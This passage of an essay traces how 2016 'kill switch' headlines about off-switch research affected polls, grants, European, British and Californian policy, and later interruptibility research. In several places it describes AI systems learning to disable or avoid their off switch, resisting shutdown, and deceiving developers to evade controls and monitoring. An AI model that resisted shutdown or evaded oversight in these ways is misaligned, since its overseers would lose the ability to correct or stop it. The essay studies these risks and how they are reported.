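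A bigger difficulty is that tone doesn't indicate accuracy. Newsweek's line about saving the world is very positive, but it is wrong. The statement that a robot may learn to disable its off switch sounds alarming, but it is a fair summary of why Orseau and Armstrong wrote their paper. A tone score would rate the inaccurate sentence as friendlier than the accurate one. Tone also differs from outlook. Fast and Horvitz wrote that they paid people to judge optimism because ordinary sentiment analysis doesn't capture it. For example, an article on software that finds tumours early is hopeful but full of words like "cancer" and "death".

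Software that searches for the word "Skynet" would also count jokes and denials as alarm. The Register told its readers "Skynet this ain't", and Snopes and several other outlets mentioned Skynet to calm people down. A human reader would usually notice the difference, but might still miss the most common fault in the coverage of the off-switch papers, a bad headline on a decent article. Fast and Horvitz's workers saw one paragraph at a time, so they could not compare the headline with the text.

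These researchers' counts are good evidence that the press as a whole was not hostile to AI and seldom wrote about losing control of it. But none of the researchers checked articles against the research the articles reported, so the counts can't settle Lipton's argument with his reader about how much of the coverage was bad. Settling it would require comparing a random sample of news reports on AI research with the papers they covered.

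## Whether the coverage changed public beliefs about controlling AI

A report can misdescribe a paper without changing what its readers believe. To show that the kill switch stories changed people's minds, researchers would have had to find out who read them and survey the same people before and after June 2016. They would also have needed to ask about control specifically, such as whether people can always stop a machine that has an off switch, because someone can be nervous about AI without having a view on off switches. People who saw only the headlines might have become more likely to say yes, while those who read as far as the part about the disabled red button might have become more likely to say no.

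Nobody appears to have studied whether the stories changed their readers' beliefs about controlling AI. Ordinary polls are a poor substitute, even when they include a relevant question, because the stories probably reached only a small part of the public. Suppose that 5% of adults read one and that it changed the minds of a tenth of them. The national figure would move by half a percentage point, while a poll of 2,000 people has a margin of error of about two points. Steady poll results therefore wouldn't show that the stories had no effect on their readers, and a large jump would almost certainly have had another cause.

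### Opinion before and after June 2016

Many people were already afraid of AI when the stories appeared. In March 2016 the British Science Association released a survey in which 36% of the public believed AI threatens humanity's long-term survival, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). AI Impacts, a research group that collects such surveys, lists an American poll from 2018 in which 32% called AI a threat to humans and 24% said it was no threat. The polls used different questions in different countries, so the lower figure doesn't mean that fear declined, but the results don't suggest that it rose sharply either.

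The best before-and-after figures are about robots. Interviewers for Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, questioned a new sample of people face to face in March 2012, December 2014 and March 2017. Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, compared the answers of 80,396 people in 27 countries. The interviewers described a robot as a machine that can help people "without constant guidance or instruction", such as a robot cleaner. They then asked people for their general opinion of robots and how comfortable they would feel with particular uses. Scores in the table run from 0 to 9, and higher scores are more favourable.

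| | March 2012 | December 2014 | March 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General opinion of robots | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 |
| A robot helping you at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| A robot operating on you | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| Robots caring for elderly or infirm people | – | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | – | 2.71 | 2.87 |

Europeans became less keen on robots, but the decline began well before the kill switch stories. The share with a positive view dropped from 70% to 64% between 2012 and 2014, according to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining*. If the general score had kept falling at its earlier rate, it would have reached about 5.85 by March 2017, and it was 5.79. That leaves only 0.06 points to attribute to everything new in the preceding 27 months, including AlphaGo's victory, a great deal of news about automation, and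 the stories about Google's red button.

The only large fall in comfort was with robots at work. People became slightly more comfortable with robot surgeons and driverless cars, even though a machine that nobody can stop would be especially frightening in those roles. This looks more like worry about jobs than worry about whether machines can be shut down.

One Eurobarometer question, on whether robots need careful management, comes a little closer to the subject of control. In 2014, 89% of people agreed that they do, two points fewer than in 2012, according to Juretzki's *Fresh Eurobarometer on Robotics*. The figure was 88% in 2017, when the question also covered AI, and 84% in a later survey about AI in the workplace, according to the European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Agreement was so high from the start that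 it could hardly rise. People could also have taken "careful management" to mean anything from privacy rules to an off switch.

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford, asked Americans a similar question, and 82% agreed. According to AI Impacts, they collected 2,387 responses and reduced them to a matched sample of 2,000. After reading a short explanation of AI, 41% supported developing it and 22% opposed it. The questionnaire in GovAI's *Appendix B* also covers "global risks", meaning events that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. The survey gives a detailed picture of American opinion two years after the kill switch stories, but there was no earlier round to compare it with.

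### What people imagined AI to be

A single survey can show what people had in mind when they read a headline about an off switch. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a survey of 1,078 people in the UK. Of the 622 who described AI in their own words, 42% wrote about computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions, and a quarter mentioned robots. Thirty-six people wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy".

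The researchers then showed people eight statements about what AI might do. One was that it "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which 44% had heard in the media or in conversation. This idea concerned 45% and excited 7%. It seemed likely to 30% and unlikely to 16%. More people (55%) had heard that AI might replace humans in jobs and relationships and make them over-reliant on machines.

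Cave and colleagues labelled the statement about powerful computers "Uprising", but respondents saw only the statement, which mentions neither rebellion nor off switches. Someone thinking of AlphaGo could have agreed with it as readily as someone thinking of the Terminator.

People with higher incomes and more education were more likely to have heard the statement than people with less of both (47% to 39%), which is weak evidence against the idea that sensational newspapers spread this fear. The difference surprised Cave and colleagues, because British tabloids often put pictures of the Terminator beside even harmless AI news. But social class is only a rough guide to what people read, and many of the kill switch stories ran on technology sites, whose readers may well have been better off than average.

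Robots also seem to frighten people more than software does. *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017) reported on a survey for the Royal Society in which people in Britain were more afraid of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease. Anyone who pictures AI as a robot will probably picture its off switch as a button on its body. A headline about a big red button fits this image much better than a paper about what an agent learns from interruptions does. So the reports may have reinforced a mistake that many readers had already made.

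### Experiments with words and pictures

An experiment can separate the effect of a message from what its readers already know. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) ran one with 1,936 American adults in March 2020, reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. Everyone read a definition of AI. Some also read that it could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both messages. The researchers took these themes from earlier work on AI news, including Obozintsev's *From Skynet to Siri* (2018).

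They also randomly assigned people to see different pictures. One group saw the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, another saw two real household robots, and another saw film villains, including a Terminator and the logo of Skynet. The rest saw no picture. Everyone then answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI, and the researchers combined the answers into a support score from 0 to 4.

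| Message | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Hopeful | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| None | 2.50 |
| Frightening | 2.41 |

Only the difference between the hopeful and frightening messages was statistically significant, and the frightening message made no significant difference compared with reading no message. The significant difference was 0.17 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had read the hopeful message would be more favourable about 55% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

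The pictures made no significant difference by themselves, but they did in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains with the frightening message, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Alexa and Siri with the hopeful one. These were the two most extreme of 16 groups, so the gap of almost half a point exaggerates what a picture usually does. But it suggests that a picture of the Terminator does less harm above a calm article than above an alarming one.

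People received a single one-sentence message and gave their opinions immediately. Bingaman and colleagues pointed out that longer or repeated messages might have stronger effects. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about a threat to humanity also had only a modest effect.

Researchers can test people's understanding of AI as well as their attitudes. The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to explain social issues, gave people different definitions of AI and questioned them before and after. According to its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 21% said their understanding of AI had changed. The two best definitions made people more aware that AI detects patterns in data and less inclined to think of it as sentient or conscious. If a short definition can correct people's understanding of AI, a short news report could presumably distort it.

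But none of these researchers gave people an article about an off switch, or asked afterwards whether one would work. They could easily test this by having some people read only Business Insider's headline about the big red button, others the whole article, and others the Future of Humanity Institute's example of the Mars rover. They could then ask everyone whether a machine with an off switch might still escape control. The results would show how such reports can affect readers, though not how many people they affected in 2016.

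### Films, famous people and chatbots

Famous people had been linking AI with human extinction long before the kill switch stories. In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk* (2020), Neri and Cozman studied Twitter messages from 2007 to 2018 and found that people mostly associated the risk of AI with existential risk. This association became popular after the last quarter of 2014, when Musk and Hawking gave their best-known warnings. Bill Gates soon said he was also "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence" (*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, 2019). Neri and Cozman traced the fear to experts' public statements, since no actual disaster had happened.

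Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, called some of these experts "prestigious commentators" whose knowledge of AI was questionable, whatever they had achieved in other fields. But the dates matter more here than their qualifications, because by June 2016 Twitter users had been discussing AI as a threat to humanity for about a year and a half.

Twitter users are not a representative sample of the public, and somebody who passes on a warning may be making fun of it. The influence of celebrities is also hard to separate from that of the press, since most people learned of Musk's warnings only through news reports. Those warnings could explain public fear without the off-switch reports, but not without news coverage in general.

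Films are an older influence and harder to measure. Fourteen of the people who described AI for Cave and colleagues mentioned fiction, and every specific work they named was a film or television series. Six named Steven Spielberg's *A.I.*, and only two named *The Terminator*. The researchers rightly thought these numbers were too small to support a conclusion.

Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to testing whether coverage changed beliefs, because they recorded both what Americans read and watched and how their support for AI changed. People who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI as progress and also more likely to describe it as a danger. Following technology news predicted changes in support for AI, while watching science fiction and talking about technology were related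 to such changes only under some conditions. But "technology news" includes phone reviews as well as stories about kill switches, and support for AI is different from beliefs about how to control it.

Research on other subjects gives some reason to expect that the off-switch stories had little effect on public beliefs. Bruinsma and colleagues summarise a long-standing finding that news coverage influences what people think about more than what they conclude. In Sweden, subjects that got a lot of coverage in the traditional news came to seem more important to the public, but researchers found no such effect for subjects that got little. Off switches got very little coverage, and even losing control of AI, a much broader subject, was only a small part of AI news.

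The big change in the polls came later. In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, 61% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos that AI poses risks to humanity and 22% disagreed, according to Slashdot's *AI Threatens Humanity's Future, 61% of Americans Say*. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Wording probably explains some of the increase since 2018, because people may be "concerned" about a possible threat more readily than they would call AI a threat outright, but it is unlikely to explain the whole rise from about a third to nearly three quarters.

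Articles from 2016 are unlikely to have caused a rise that came so many years later. ChatGPT let people try a capable AI for themselves, and Ryazanov and colleagues noted that Google searches for AI surged immediately after its launch. The danger also began to seem closer. In 2025, 49% of Americans expected AI that far exceeds human abilities within five years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that by autumn 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown.

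Using a chatbot doesn't necessarily frighten people. In Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 American adults, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), people who used AI every day were among the most likely to support developing advanced AI without restrictions, at 39%. This doesn't show that experience reassured them, because enthusiasts may use AI more.

### Wanting an off switch and trusting one

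Coverage can make people more afraid of AI, and it can also mislead them into thinking that an off switch is enough to control a machine. These effects could even work against each other, since a reader who learned from a headline that Google had built a big red button might have worried less but understood the problem worse. Learning that a robot may have a reason to disable its button might instead have left a reader more worried and better informed.

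Recent polls have measured people's worry about controlling AI much better than their understanding of it. Ortutay and Sanders reported that about eight in ten Americans think it is extremely or very important for their government to keep AI under human control, and Labow (2026) led the pollsters' own summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, with the same finding. People who agree on this can still have completely different ideas of what control requires.

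In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American group that polls voters on AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters whether the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The institute's report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 86% agreed and 6% disagreed. Voters only had to agree or disagree, whereas most of the institute's policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection, so this question probably drew more agreement than one that included an objection would have.

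The pollsters did not specify how the switch would work, and noted that the term can cover restrictions on computer chips, cutting off a model's users, or shutting off the power to a data centre. A voter who thinks that pulling a plug would be enough would agree with the statement. Somebody who had read "Corrigibility" would also agree, and would have better reason to, because Soares and colleagues could not provide a guarantee. The 86% therefore shows that off switches are popular, but not that people think one would be enough.

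Support for a guaranteed switch was lower, at 74%, among voters under 35, who were at most 24 when the kill switch stories appeared. This doesn't show that older voters remember the headlines, because they were also much more worried about AI in general, and that worry could have many other causes.

In autumn 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette ran the survey that came closest to addressing the shutdown problem. It asked people whether AI could already do various things, would be able to later, or never would. Just under half correctly answered that AI can already deceive people, and fewer knew that it can already act to prevent its own shutdown. Yet 66% thought that the risk of AI becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop superhuman systems.

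More people accepted loss of control as a danger than knew about the behaviour that the off-switch papers tried to prevent. We would expect this if people had picked up the alarm in the headlines but not the explanation underneath. But people who had only seen *The Terminator* might well give the same answers. The questions also differ, since one is about today's systems and the other about future ones. Somebody who didn't know that AI can already resist shutdown did not necessarily believe that a switch always works. They may have been unsure, or may have expected AI to resist shutdown within three years.

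In this survey, 77% of the people who knew most about what AI can do thought that the risk of uncontrollable systems was a good reason not to develop them, compared with 52% of those who knew least. But the knowledge score included the questions on deception and shutdown. People who already expected AI to behave badly would have got those questions right without knowing much about the technology, so part of the link between knowledge and worry may come from how the researchers built the score.

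None of these pollsters asked whether people could simply switch off an advanced AI that went wrong, and no earlier national poll seems to have asked it either. So nobody knows how common the mistaken idea is. Pollsters could still ask now, but the answers wouldn't show what people believed in May 2016.

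## Whether the coverage moved funders and lawmakers

Funders and lawmakers, unlike most newspaper readers, leave dated documents that often explain their decisions. The dates can rule out a story's influence, since a 2016 story can't have prompted a 2015 grant, but a decision made after a story may still have had another cause. A donor's or legislator's own mention of the press is better evidence of influence.

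### The money came first

The Future of Life Institute announced Musk's gift of $10 million on 15 January 2015, three days after it published the open letter and more than 16 months before the first story about a red button. Musk gave the letter's signatories as his reason. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, according to Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), and he added that he agreed with them. He had also attended the conference behind the letter and was an adviser to a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, according to the centre's notice, CSER (2015), so he did not need press coverage to learn about the subject.

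A day after Musk's gift was announced, the Christian Science Monitor covered it under the headline *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015), though most of the money in the grant programme was for technical research. The institute did not seem to mind such reports. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) listed the Monitor, Wired and Mashable in a "sampling" of the coverage.

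The institute then invited researchers to apply for about $6 million of the money. Nearly 300 did, and by 1 July it was funding 37 projects. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, added $1,186,000 because it thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover. It also did so because Musk's gift had to be paid out at $2 million a year for three years, so any project shorter than three years would have left some of the gift unspent.

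Several people who worked on off switches, or their close colleagues, received grants. Fallenstein, who co-wrote "Corrigibility", received one for work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human interests, and Russell received about $340,000. Armstrong's institute shared £1 million with the Cambridge centre, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). The press reported these grants in its usual style, as in the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. But all three groups received their money 11 months before anyone wrote about Google's kill switch, so that coverage could not have prompted the grants.

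Only the next large grant came late enough that those stories could have influenced it. On 29 August 2016, 12 weeks after the stories began, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy to support its launch at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy (2016) explained that an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a field, let existing researchers spend more time on it, and make it easier for others to join. It also thought Russell was more focused on the dangers than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority.

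Open Philanthropy did not mention the press in this explanation. The closest it came was calling Russell "an effective communicator". It had named AI as a priority in March 2015 and had several times discussed supporting his work. Earlier in 2016, it decided to make AI a major priority for the year, and planning for a centre then became more concrete. The kill switch stories could have encouraged somebody, but the grant makes sense without them.

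| Date | Grant | Amount | Main stated reason | First red-button stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Musk to the Future of Life Institute | $10 million | Leading researchers thought safety important | 16 months later |
| July 2015 | Open Philanthropy to the same programme | $1,186,000 | More good proposals than money | 11 months later |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy to the Berkeley center | $5,555,550 | To build an academic field | 12 weeks earlier |

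### What worried the donors

Open Philanthropy, the only funder known to have weighed the coverage, discussed publicity when it explained its 2015 grant. Volunteers ran the Future of Life Institute, and no public relations professional had worked on the grants, even though they attracted "a reasonable amount of press coverage". Open Philanthropy considered this a minor risk and was "pleased overall" with how the publicity had gone, although headlines that year described Musk as fighting a robot uprising and evil AI.

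The funder was more concerned about politics. It thought work on AI safety might draw attention to the field, which might lead to "counterproductive regulation", but on balance it expected its grants to make such regulation less likely. Politicians can notice a large donation as well as a headline, so this concern isn't quite a complaint about journalism.

Funding for the research grew, although Conn had expected public distaste to make it harder to fund. By October 2016 Open Philanthropy had given about $7.5 million for work on the risks of AI, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which introduced the news with "Research funding for AI risk soars". Open Philanthropy's second five-year grant to Russell's centre, listed in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence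 (2021)* (2021), is $11,955,246, more than twice the first.

That counts against a strong version of Conn's claim, in which lurid stories stop the funding. It doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which funding would have grown faster with better reporting. Most of the money came from a few very rich people who took advice from researchers and were unlikely to be put off by a silly headline. When Open Philanthropy made its first Berkeley grant, it forecast a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation in its field. It planned to ask its technical advisers about that reputation, not the public. Public distaste would matter more to a government agency or a charity that depends on small donations.

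Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to give the Berkeley centre substantial money soon. A new field has few funders anyway, though Conn could have taken this as a sign that the subject's reputation was keeping other donors away.

Any harm from the coverage may be easier to find among researchers who passed up a chance at funding. In the 2015 competition, some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the first and second rounds, and few of the funded projects dealt with deep learning. Respected machine learning laboratories might have behaved this way if the headlines had made AI safety embarrassing. But the applicants who told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing complained about having to write long proposals for modest grants. The organisers had told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Those applicants stayed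 in, however, and Open Philanthropy had no opportunity to ask the ones who left why.

### A switch in a European annex

Most laws and resolutions about off switches concern people's ability to cut the power, while the papers on the shutdown problem are about whether a machine will work against people who try to do so.

The European Parliament's best-known line on kill switches predates the stories about Google by a few days. It appears in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), a draft resolution dated 31 May, one day before MIRI announced the interruptibility paper and three days before Business Insider's report. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist member from Luxembourg, drafted it for the legal affairs committee, which had set up a working group on robots in January 2015. An annex contains a model "licence" that, straight after a line about privacy, advises robot designers to include "obvious opt-out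 mechanisms (kill switches)", as long as these are "consistent with reasonable design objectives".

The committee also did not need journalists to supply its science fiction references. Its draft begins with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, and a footnote sets out Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The committee also warned that within a few decades AI might surpass human intellect and challenge "humanity's capacity to control its own creation", and perhaps the survival of the species.

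The full European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* on 16 February 2017, eight months after the kill switch headlines. The resolution keeps the draft's line about kill switches word for word but drops its warning about control and survival, leaving only the statement that AI could surpass human intellect in the long term. If the headlines had frightened members, the final text might have contained stronger warnings than the draft. Members did add a sentence calling it essential that humans "have control over intelligent machines at all times". Coverage of Google's button could have prompted that addition, but so could concern about driverless cars.

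None of this was binding. The resolution asked the European Commission to propose a law, and the code of conduct accompanying the model licence was voluntary by its own terms. New Atlas still ran the headline *EU to debate robot legal rights, mandatory "kill switches"*, though the article's first sentence correctly described a recommendation. *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017), a news report on the committee's vote, presented kill switches as the main example of the "urgent EU rules" that members wanted.

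Parliament's own press office had helped to promote this minor line. In an announcement that the Catholic doctors' federation FIAMC reprinted as *Robots*, the office gave "kill" switches for emergencies as an example of what the code should recommend. It also made clear that the code would be voluntary. Reporters took the switch from the press office but added the claim that it would be mandatory.

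The International Business Times also got the legal position wrong, reporting that a vote of the full Parliament could turn the proposals into EU law. But its reporter cited Bostrom's argument that a superintelligent machine could outwit its operators and disable any kill switch. Delvaux's committee had recommended fitting a switch without considering whether a machine might interfere with it.

The EU later passed a binding rule in its AI Act, adopted in 2024. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. Soares and colleagues had warned that stopping everything at once can itself be dangerous, and the safe-state requirement addresses that difficulty. But the rule mainly concerns whether the button works, rather than how the system may have learned to respond to it.

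### The BBC in a parliamentary report

In Britain, a news story did reach a parliamentary report. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI on 22 March 2016 and published its findings on 12 October, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. In a passage on checking that AI systems behave as intended, the MPs wrote that DeepMind and Oxford academics were reportedly developing a "kill switch". Their footnote cites a BBC story of 8 June, "Google developing kill switch for AI".

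The MPs handled the story better than many journalists had. They defined the switch as code that would let people interrupt a system repeatedly without its learning to avoid or manipulate the interruptions. That is close to what Orseau and Armstrong wanted, and the MPs' text is one of the few official ones about a machine that doesn't work against its off switch. But they described a set of proofs as something under development. In the next sentence they discussed "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and cited the paper itself. They could have cited the interruptibility paper directly too, especially as DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute had both given evidence to the inquiry.

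The story had little visible effect beyond that sentence. The inquiry was under way before the story appeared, and the MPs used it as an example of research, not as a reason for a new rule. Their press release, carried by WiredGov as *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), focused on skills and the government's lack of a strategy. Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn* quoted the acting chair, Tania Mathias, who said AI was still far from the robots of Star Wars and that it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations".

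President Obama talked about switching off AI in the same month, in an interview with Wired. Joi Ito, who directed the MIT Media Lab, had said that a general AI would need a dozen or more breakthroughs, so people could watch for them. Obama replied that you just need "somebody close to the power cord" to pull it out of the wall in time. He was joking, and Wired's transcript marks the laugh. The joke relies on a common assumption, which Bostrom and Omohundro had questioned, that someone will notice the danger and that the machine will not have prepared for it.

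The Obama administration also published a report on AI that October. Mlot (2016), in *White House*, described its call for long-term investment in research and for study of AI's ethical and security implications, under a headline telling readers not to worry about killer robots. Neither the joke nor the report shows any sign of being influenced by the June headlines, and people had been proposing to unplug dangerous computers for decades.

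### A promise called a switch

By May 2024 the phrase had moved further from its original meaning. At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable. If they could not keep a model's risks below that level, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies joined later.

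Sloan (2024) reported the agreement for Fortune in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, under a headline that also mentioned preventing "Terminator-style risks". The article explains that the "so-called kill switch" is a policy of halting development, quotes the commitment accurately, and points out that the agreement had no legal force and set no specific thresholds. Das (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, wrote in the headline that the companies would "add" a kill switch to AI, as though it were a component, but described a policy in the text. AP's *Seoul AI summit opens with companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI* (2024) used the looser phrase "pulling the plug", which a reader can more easily take as a figure of speech.

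Headlines about the interruptibility paper had described a property of a learning algorithm as a device, and headlines about the Seoul commitments made the same mistake with a promise by managers. The commitments include no switch and don't require a company to be able to turn off a model that is already running. The only resistance to carrying them out would come from a company with money at stake.

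Ministers at the same summit addressed something closer to the shutdown problem. In the statement that the UK government published at the summit's close, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI systems that might evade human oversight through deception or manipulation. The kill switch headlines mentioned the companies' promise but not this agreement.

### From a shutdown duty to a duty to report

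California came closest to requiring what the headlines described. Senate Bill 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers, before they began training a very large model, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, operators of large computer clusters would also have had to be able to cut off customers training advanced models. California Compute, a website explaining the bill, noted that people called the requirement a "kill switch". The nickname was fairer here than in Seoul, because the bill would have required a working way to stop a machine.

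The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control. This spared companies that release their models for anyone to download, since they cannot recall those copies. But it also excluded escaped copies, the ones people would most want to switch off. The bill's drafters had thought of this possibility, because they counted the "escape" of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as a safety incident, along with critical failures of technical controls, according to Inside Global Tech's summary.

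In a sense, the bill also required a model that would not resist, since a developer whose model can block a shutdown lacks the ability to shut it down. However, a developer could test the switch on a model that had no reason to interfere, pass, and learn nothing about a more capable model that did. "Corrigibility" was about this gap.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, which dropped the shutdown requirement but made large developers report certain serious incidents to the state. These include cases outside testing where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Such behaviour can defeat an off switch, but developers have to report it only after it happens.

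| Text | What it provides | Which problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| UK committee report, 2016 | Describes research on interruptible agents | A machine that works against interruption |
| European Parliament resolution, 2017 | Advises designers to fit kill switches | Cutting the power |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Requires a stop control on high-risk systems | Cutting the power |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Companies promise to hold back models that are too risky | Neither |
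| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Would have required a full shutdown ability | Cutting the power |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Requires reports of dangerous deception by models | A machine that works against its controls |

The 2016 coverage clearly influenced only the first of these. The later texts came out of a much larger debate about AI, and "kill switch" is such a common phrase that its use in 2024 is no evidence that anyone remembered Google's red button.

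### "Branding is hard"

The term "off switch" has since gained another meaning from within the field. Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, the organisation behind "Corrigibility", told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that the world needs to build an "off-switch". According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he meant the "technical, institutional and legal capability" to impose strict limits on developing and spreading the most powerful general systems, if governments ever want to, rather than a button on a machine or a machine designed to allow its use.

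Such a switch would consist of agreements between countries and the means to verify and enforce them. MIRI had drafted a model treaty and begun listing the parts it would need. Bourgon admitted that governments were nowhere near having the political will to use it, and wanted them to build the capability first so that they would have the option.

"Branding is hard," Bourgon conceded, explaining that an off-switch in this sense would not shut down all AI development. A legislator who heard only the term could easily imagine the device in the 2016 headlines or the shutdown ability in SB 1047. No reporter was to blame for this confusion. Bourgon, like Orseau and Armstrong with their button, had chosen a vivid name for something complicated, but was there to correct the impression it gave.

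The proposal also avoids the problem that MIRI's researchers failed to solve in 2015. If nobody knows how to build a powerful machine that will let people switch it off, governments can try to stop companies from building powerful machines. They would need to detect secret training and persuade rival countries to comply, which is hard for different reasons but doesn't require knowing how to control a machine that doesn't yet exist.

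## Whether the coverage changed what researchers took the problem to be

Unlike most newspaper readers, AI researchers could check the kill switch stories against the paper's proofs, and some of them complained. MIRI called the coverage "often hyperbolic" the same month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's June 2016 Newsletter* (2016), though it listed seven of the outlets. The Future of Humanity Institute sounded happier. It counted over 100 media articles that mentioned the paper and noted that Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, had pinned tweets about it.

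A machine learning researcher could therefore have heard of the paper from a headline, from DeepMind's founders or from the conference programme. Those who wrote about the press coverage had mostly read the paper. It is harder to find out what everyone else in the field believed and whether the coverage influenced them.

### Two cars and a working brake

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and two colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL, cites in its opening paragraph stories from Business Insider, Newsweek and Wired about "Google's big red button". The four researchers called this description misleading because "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". They wrote that the hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid being switched off.

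Their example has two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars are still learning, and they earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for getting too close to the car in front, so they would normally learn to drive fast and keep their distance. But Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is right behind him, because he is afraid of a collision. Bob's car learns that following too closely loses it a little reward but keeps the traffic moving, so it stays close behind Adam's. When it snows, Adam wants to slow down but doesn't dare to because Bob's car is too close.

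Adam's brake works in this story, and neither car has interfered with it. A reader who thought the problem was how to fit a kill switch would find nothing wrong with either car. Bob's car has also learned from interruptions to the other car, which couldn't happen in Orseau and Armstrong's paper because it considers only one agent.

Giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm doesn't solve this. Orseau and Armstrong had compared an agent with the best possible policy for its environment, but with several agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and they are all still changing. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore dropped the comparison and instead required that agents keep trying every action in every situation, and that interruptions not affect how an agent revises its estimates after a given experience.

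Whether agents pass this test depends on what they can see. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a point if they choose the same number. The second agent currently prefers 1 but picks at random one time in five, so it chooses 0 in 10% of rounds. Now somebody tries to interrupt it in every round, and 90% of the attempts succeed and force it to choose 1, so it chooses 0 in only 1% of rounds. When the first agent chooses 0, it now earns a point 1% of the time instead of 10%. If it sees only its own choices and score, it can't tell that the interruptions caused the drop.

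If each agent can see what all the others did, Q-learning is safely interruptible, because an agent can learn a separate value for every combination of actions. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations to learn about in every situation. For agents that see only their own actions, El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed sending all of them a signal when any one is interrupted, so that they can leave that step out of their learning.

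Leaving out interrupted steps sounds like the remedy that Orseau and Armstrong had warned against. El Mhamdi and colleagues cite the same counterexample but prove that their version avoids the bias. In their model, an interruption changes only what the agents do, not how the world responds, so the remaining steps still accurately show what each action leads to.

The coverage doesn't seem to have confused these four researchers. They used it as a popular mistake to argue against, much as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had used the Tech Insider interview.

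### A correction that also misdescribed the method

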